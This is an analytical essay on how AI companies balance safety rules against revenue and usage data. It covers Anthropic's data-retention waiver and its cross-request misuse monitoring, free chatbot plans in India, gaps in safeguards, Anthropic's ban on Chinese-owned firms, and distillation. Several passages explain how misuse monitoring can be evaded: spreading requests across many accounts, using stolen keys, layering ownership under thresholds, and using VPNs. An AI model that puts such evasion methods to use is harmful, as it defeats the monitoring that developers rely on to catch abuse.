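The clearest loss came during the wait for EFS. In a mid-August report, Anthropic called storage "essential" for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests. Eighteen days later, it waived the requirement for eligible customers, although it had no replacement ready. The waiver lasted at least 83 days, about as long as the rule had applied to everyone. It also covered Fable 5.1. In Anthropic's tests, the underlying model, with its cybersecurity safeguards off, had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model the company had released.

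The danger was probably modest. Anthropic could still block individual requests, and because it kept the results of those checks under ZDR, it could presumably notice an account that repeatedly triggered its filters. The customers were also established companies that Anthropic had judged eligible. But it had lost its best way to detect a stolen key whose requests each looked normal, which was the threat these companies were most likely to face.

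EFS restores scanning across requests, so Anthropic's claim to have kept the monitoring is largely correct. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the scanning works. Help Net Security noted that Anthropic did not disclose in September how far back the scanning goes. Anthropic had also not argued by then that 30 days was the right length. A longer window would reveal slower misuse but require storing more confidential text.

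The new system also relies on customers to act. A bank's security team is well placed to recognise a stolen password, because it can ask the employee. A small firm may not have anyone to read the reports. If the customer is responsible for the misuse, a report sent only to that customer will not stop it. OpenAI's design addresses this by giving OpenAI enough information to decide whether to act against the account. Anthropic says that EFS lets it "detect and respond to misuse", but its announcement describes flags going to the customer and does not explain what Anthropic receives.

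Anthropic has also given up a chance to learn from customers' conversations. Under the June rule, it could use stored conversations to study new ways around its safeguards. Under EFS, its own reviewers no longer see flagged conversations, and it does not use customers' text to train even its misuse classifiers. It will have to improve those classifiers with other data, such as consumer chats.

### Customers' secrets and Anthropic's revenue

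Anthropic does not train on these customers' conversations without permission, so when one left, it lost revenue but little or no training data. This suggests that it loosened the rule to protect its revenue rather than its supply of user data.

Anthropic probably did not adopt the rule to collect valuable training data, because it later accepted a design in which customers hold the text. A company that wanted the text for training would have resisted that change, but one that wanted it for monitoring could accept it as long as its software could still scan the text. The 30-day limit is also evidence against a training motive, since Anthropic keeps the consumer chats it may train on for up to five years.

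Anthropic's retention rule was a safety measure that required more user data, and it drove away customers who did not want to supply any. Although data and safety usually conflict, a wish for either would have favoured keeping this rule, while commercial pressure worked against it.

Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, presents the change as Anthropic following OpenAI's lead in response to customers' objections. That fairly describes September, when Anthropic restored zero data retention (ZDR) before it had anything to replace the monitoring, but it fits the November system less well. Anthropic could have gone back to ZDR permanently and avoided months of engineering and the work of persuading banks to store text they would rather not have. Instead, it rebuilt the monitoring in a form its customers would accept.

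## Free plans in India and blocked access from China

A developer can gain or lose far more users by choosing which countries to serve than by adjusting a safety filter. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI, Google and the AI search company Perplexity offered hundreds of millions of people in India free access to paid plans. That September, Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies from using Claude anywhere in the world.

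### The offers and their take-up

Reuters' *With freebies, OpenAI, Google vie for Indian users and training data* (2025) describes the three offers:

| Company | Plan | Free period | Who could claim it | Usual price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Pro | 12 months | Customers of the mobile network Airtel | $200 a year |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Go | 12 months | Everyone in India | $54 a year in India |
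| Google | Gemini AI Pro | 18 months | 500 million customers of the mobile network Reliance Jio | $400 for the period |

Perplexity's offer came first, in July 2025. According to Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026), people in India downloaded the app 5.9 million times that month, more than in the previous six months combined. Perplexity had 56 million downloads there by the time it closed the offer to new users in January 2026. Downloads of ChatGPT and Claude stayed roughly level while Perplexity's climbed, so a general rise in interest in AI doesn't explain the jump.

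The effect of the other two offers is less clear. In December 2025, 73 million people in India used ChatGPT each day, about seven times as many as a year earlier and more than twice as many as in the US. But ChatGPT Go had been free only since November, so some of that growth came before the offer. Gemini's daily users rose 15% to 17 million in the weeks after the Jio offer began, an increase of about 2.2 million, equivalent to less than half a percent of Jio's customers.

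OpenAI can train on these users' chats unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?*. Google appeared to have the same default in King and colleagues' study, which did not cover Perplexity.

However, OpenAI could already train on chats from the ordinary free plan, so the offer could add to its data only by attracting new users or getting existing ones to write more. Anees Hassan, a PhD student in Hyderabad, told Reuters that the ordinary free plan had not been enough because of its chat limits. Hassan now used free subscriptions to the paid ChatGPT and Gemini plans for three hours a day, but had opted out of training, so the companies got no training data from this use.

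### Whether the companies wanted chats or subscribers

OpenAI's Pragya Misra described the offer on social media as part of a "continued India-first commitment" and a way to make the company's tools more accessible. Five AI analysts told Reuters that the free plans would help companies obtain training data, particularly from people who mix languages and dialects in ways that are rare in existing data.

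That argument has some merit. Each new conversation adds less value as a company collects more, so new conversations are worth most where it has few. Suppose a company has a billion conversations in English and a million in Marathi, the two collections are otherwise equally important to it, and the value of each grows with the logarithm of its size. Another million conversations would then add about 700 times as much value in Marathi as in English. But many Indians use chatbots in English. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* emphasises their use of data analysis, coding and education tools, for which the company has plenty of data from elsewhere.

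Other analysts thought the companies were mainly looking for future customers. Tarun Pathak of Counterpoint Research, quoted in the BBC's *Why tech giants are offering premium AI tools to millions of Indians*, said the plan was to get people "hooked on" generative AI before asking them to pay, though Pathak also expected the data to improve the companies' models. Nikhil Pahwa, founder of the digital policy publication MediaNama, wrote on Scroll.in that a surge in users would also help Perplexity, which was less well known than its competitors, raise money from investors.

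The companies gave up revenue. According to The Hans India's *India Emerges as Global Leader in AI App Downloads*, ChatGPT's revenue in India fell 33% in November 2025 and 32% in December. If each figure is a drop from the month before, revenue more than halved. A company that wanted data would give up revenue to gain users who supply it, but so would a company that expected to charge those users later.

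The terms of OpenAI's offer suggest that it did expect to charge these users. According to The Week's *ChatGPT Go 1-year free trial for Indian users comes with THIS catch* (2025), users had to add a payment method to get the free year, and the subscription renewed automatically unless they cancelled it. A company interested only in chats would have had no reason to require a payment method, which probably put some people off. Under the general rules in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Go promotions and referrals*, cancelling a free promotion may also end access immediately, so users have a reason to wait until the last moment and may then forget to cancel.

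### What happened when the free periods ended

The first free years of ChatGPT Go ended in November 2026. After the free year, the plan costs ₹399 a month (about $4.50) unless the user cancels, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). Kanchwala's *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* reports that some users who tried to cancel were offered three months at ₹99 each. The discount could appear after they told OpenAI that the price was a problem and that they were choosing Gemini instead.

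OpenAI would still get most of the data from a user who dropped back to the ordinary free plan, because that plan now includes unlimited everyday text chats. A discount therefore mainly protects revenue, unless the user would otherwise switch to Gemini, in which case it also protects data. OpenAI also found a way to earn money from people who never subscribe. In August 2026 it announced that it would bring ads to the Free and Go plans in India, ahead of a planned stock market listing, according to IANS's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (2026).

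Perplexity's users have had longer to decide. Begeek reported that the app had about 14 million monthly users in India in July 2026, down from a peak of 22 million but more than five times the average before the offer. As the first free years ran out, daily revenue from in-app purchases rose 9% from the previous month. Some of the increase may have come from people who forgot to cancel, because these subscriptions also renewed automatically.

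Perplexity's app still earns very little in India. The research firm Appfigures estimated that it made $156,000 there in July 2026, or about one cent per monthly user. At that rate, a user brings in about 13 cents a year. At the prices OpenAI has offered businesses for shared data, $0.50 to $5 per million tokens, the chats of someone who produces 500 tokens a day would be worth 9 to 91 cents a year.

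An average user's data could therefore be worth more to Perplexity than that user's payments. The comparison is rough. It leaves out subscriptions bought on the web and anything Airtel paid Perplexity, and it uses another company's price for business data, which may be too high for casual questions. Many users were also still in their free year. But it shows that in a country where few people pay, data could account for a large part of a user's small value to the company. Both amounts may be less than the cost of answering the user's questions.

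### Whether safeguards kept pace

Rapid growth in a new market can outpace a company's safety measures even if the company doesn't loosen any rules. ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users in India by February 2026, according to Sam Altman, whose figure appears in Powered by AI's *India’s AI boom pushes firms to trade near-term revenue for users*. If OpenAI's worldwide estimate holds in India, 0.15% of those users, or more than 150,000 people, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week.

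A detector trained mainly on English may miss some of them, especially if they write Hindi in Latin letters or switch languages mid-sentence. If it caught 90% of such users in English but only 80% in Indian languages, and all 150,000 wrote in Indian languages, the difference would leave 15,000 more people undetected each week. ChatGPT would also need information on local helplines and the languages their staff speak.

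The size of the real gap is unclear. OpenAI's October 2025 scores for sensitive conversations did not separate results by language, so they can't show whether ChatGPT responds as well in Hindi or Tamil as it does in English. A useful test would give current models matched conversations in several Indian languages and have clinicians who speak those languages judge the responses.

Age checks are a clearer case of a safeguard introduced late. Most of India's internet users are under 24, according to the BBC, and OpenAI made ChatGPT Go free there about two months before it began estimating users' ages. ChatGPT's users in other countries had the same delay, so it is not a sign that OpenAI was less careful in India.

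Neither the companies' statements nor the reporting on the free plans links a gap in these safeguards to a wish for data. Cost and a lack of attention more likely explain poor detection in an Indian language, since improving it would lose the company very few conversations. More data might even help close the gap, because training a detector to recognise distress in Marathi requires examples of how people express it.

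The companies faced little regulatory pressure when the offers began. India had passed a data protection law in 2023, but it did not specifically address AI, and the rules for implementing it were still pending in early November 2025. The BBC noted that similar offers in the European Union would have had to meet consent and data protection requirements and would have been harder to roll out on a large scale as a result.

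### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic already prohibited the use of Claude in China, but Chinese companies could get around this through subsidiaries in other countries. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations controlled by companies from regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by such companies. The rule took effect immediately and also covered companies from Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Decoder described it as the first such policy from a major US AI company.

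Anthropic's main reason was national security. It argued that governments such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of what their employees want. A subsidiary with access to Claude might therefore end up building applications for the military. Anthropic also warned that these companies could use Claude to develop their own models and compete with American companies. This concern is partly commercial, because Anthropic is one of those American companies.

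An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the company's leaders wanted to limit Beijing's military and intelligence use of its technology, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Anthropic adopted the ban before any major competitor did, even though the executive expected it to reduce revenue by the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

The ban is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up revenue for a restriction it considers important. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would give up data. The ban applied to organisations, whose conversations Anthropic does not train on by default, so the company lost little training data. Anthropic also lost few consumer chats, because it already did not serve consumers in China, where tight regulation limits foreign companies' access.

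Restrictions like this can help competitors. ChatGPT is also unavailable in China, and RTÉ reported that the absence of American chatbots had spurred the growth of models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. Those companies can now collect usage data in a large market with little American competition. If usage data gives developers a strong advantage, keeping a product out of a whole country could create the competitor that the developer hoped to hold back.

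Enforcement is difficult because an account's location does not reveal who owns the company behind it. Suppose a Chinese company owns 80% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a start-up in Singapore. The Chinese company controls both, but its indirect stake in the start-up is 48% (80% of 60%), which is below the threshold. Anthropic's broader wording about control would cover this case, but Anthropic could enforce it only if it found out about the ownership. Some people in China also reach Claude and ChatGPT through virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise their location.

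### Copying a model through its answers

In 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese developers of using large numbers of accounts to collect Claude's outputs and training models on them. In this technique, called distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate a strong model's answers to many prompts. If the accusation is right, some developers that Anthropic wanted to keep out still got the access they needed.

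Spreading requests over many accounts makes copying harder to notice. If a developer collected ten million answers through 20,000 accounts over 100 days, each account would need only five answers a day, fewer than many ordinary users request. To detect this, Anthropic would have to look for similarities between accounts, such as prompts that follow the same template. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to monitor accounts, in addition to safety. But it can only observe what an account requests and has to infer what another company did with the answers.

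Copying Claude's answers makes its usage data less exclusive. The answers reflect whatever Claude has learned from its users, so a competitor can acquire some of that learning without any users of its own. In the earlier example based on Hagiu and Wright's model, an entrant with no learned value needed a standalone advantage of about 4.1 to beat an incumbent with ten units of it. If copying let the entrant start with five units, it would need only about 1.3.

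An imitator still can't tell from the answers which ones users liked, how often people came back or what they had asked for. A company with its own users can keep learning from this information, while an imitator has to collect more answers each time the original model improves.

If competitors can easily copy what a company learns from its users, each user's data is worth less to the company, so it has less reason to relax a safety rule to keep a user. It also has more reason to restrict access for anyone who might copy its model. Anthropic's ban serves national security but also protects the company's own work, so it is weaker evidence of self-sacrifice than the lost revenue alone suggests.

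### Open-weight models and lost usage data

Some developers give up usage data by publishing their models' weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, and the original developer normally doesn't see the prompts or answers. For example, when Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, users' reactions went to Cursor, and Moonshot would have received them only if Cursor had shared them.

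Moonshot nevertheless released Kimi K2.7 Code, which beat Composer 2.5 on most of the benchmarks Cognition reported. Moonshot may have learned from users of its own services, but it achieved these results without data from people who ran its models elsewhere.

Publishing the weights also changes how a safety measure affects Moonshot's supply of user data. If Moonshot trained a model to refuse more requests, people running it on their own computers might switch to another model, but Moonshot would lose no conversations because it never had them. It would also have less control over safety, since it cannot close those users' accounts or monitor their chats, and they can retrain the model to refuse less.
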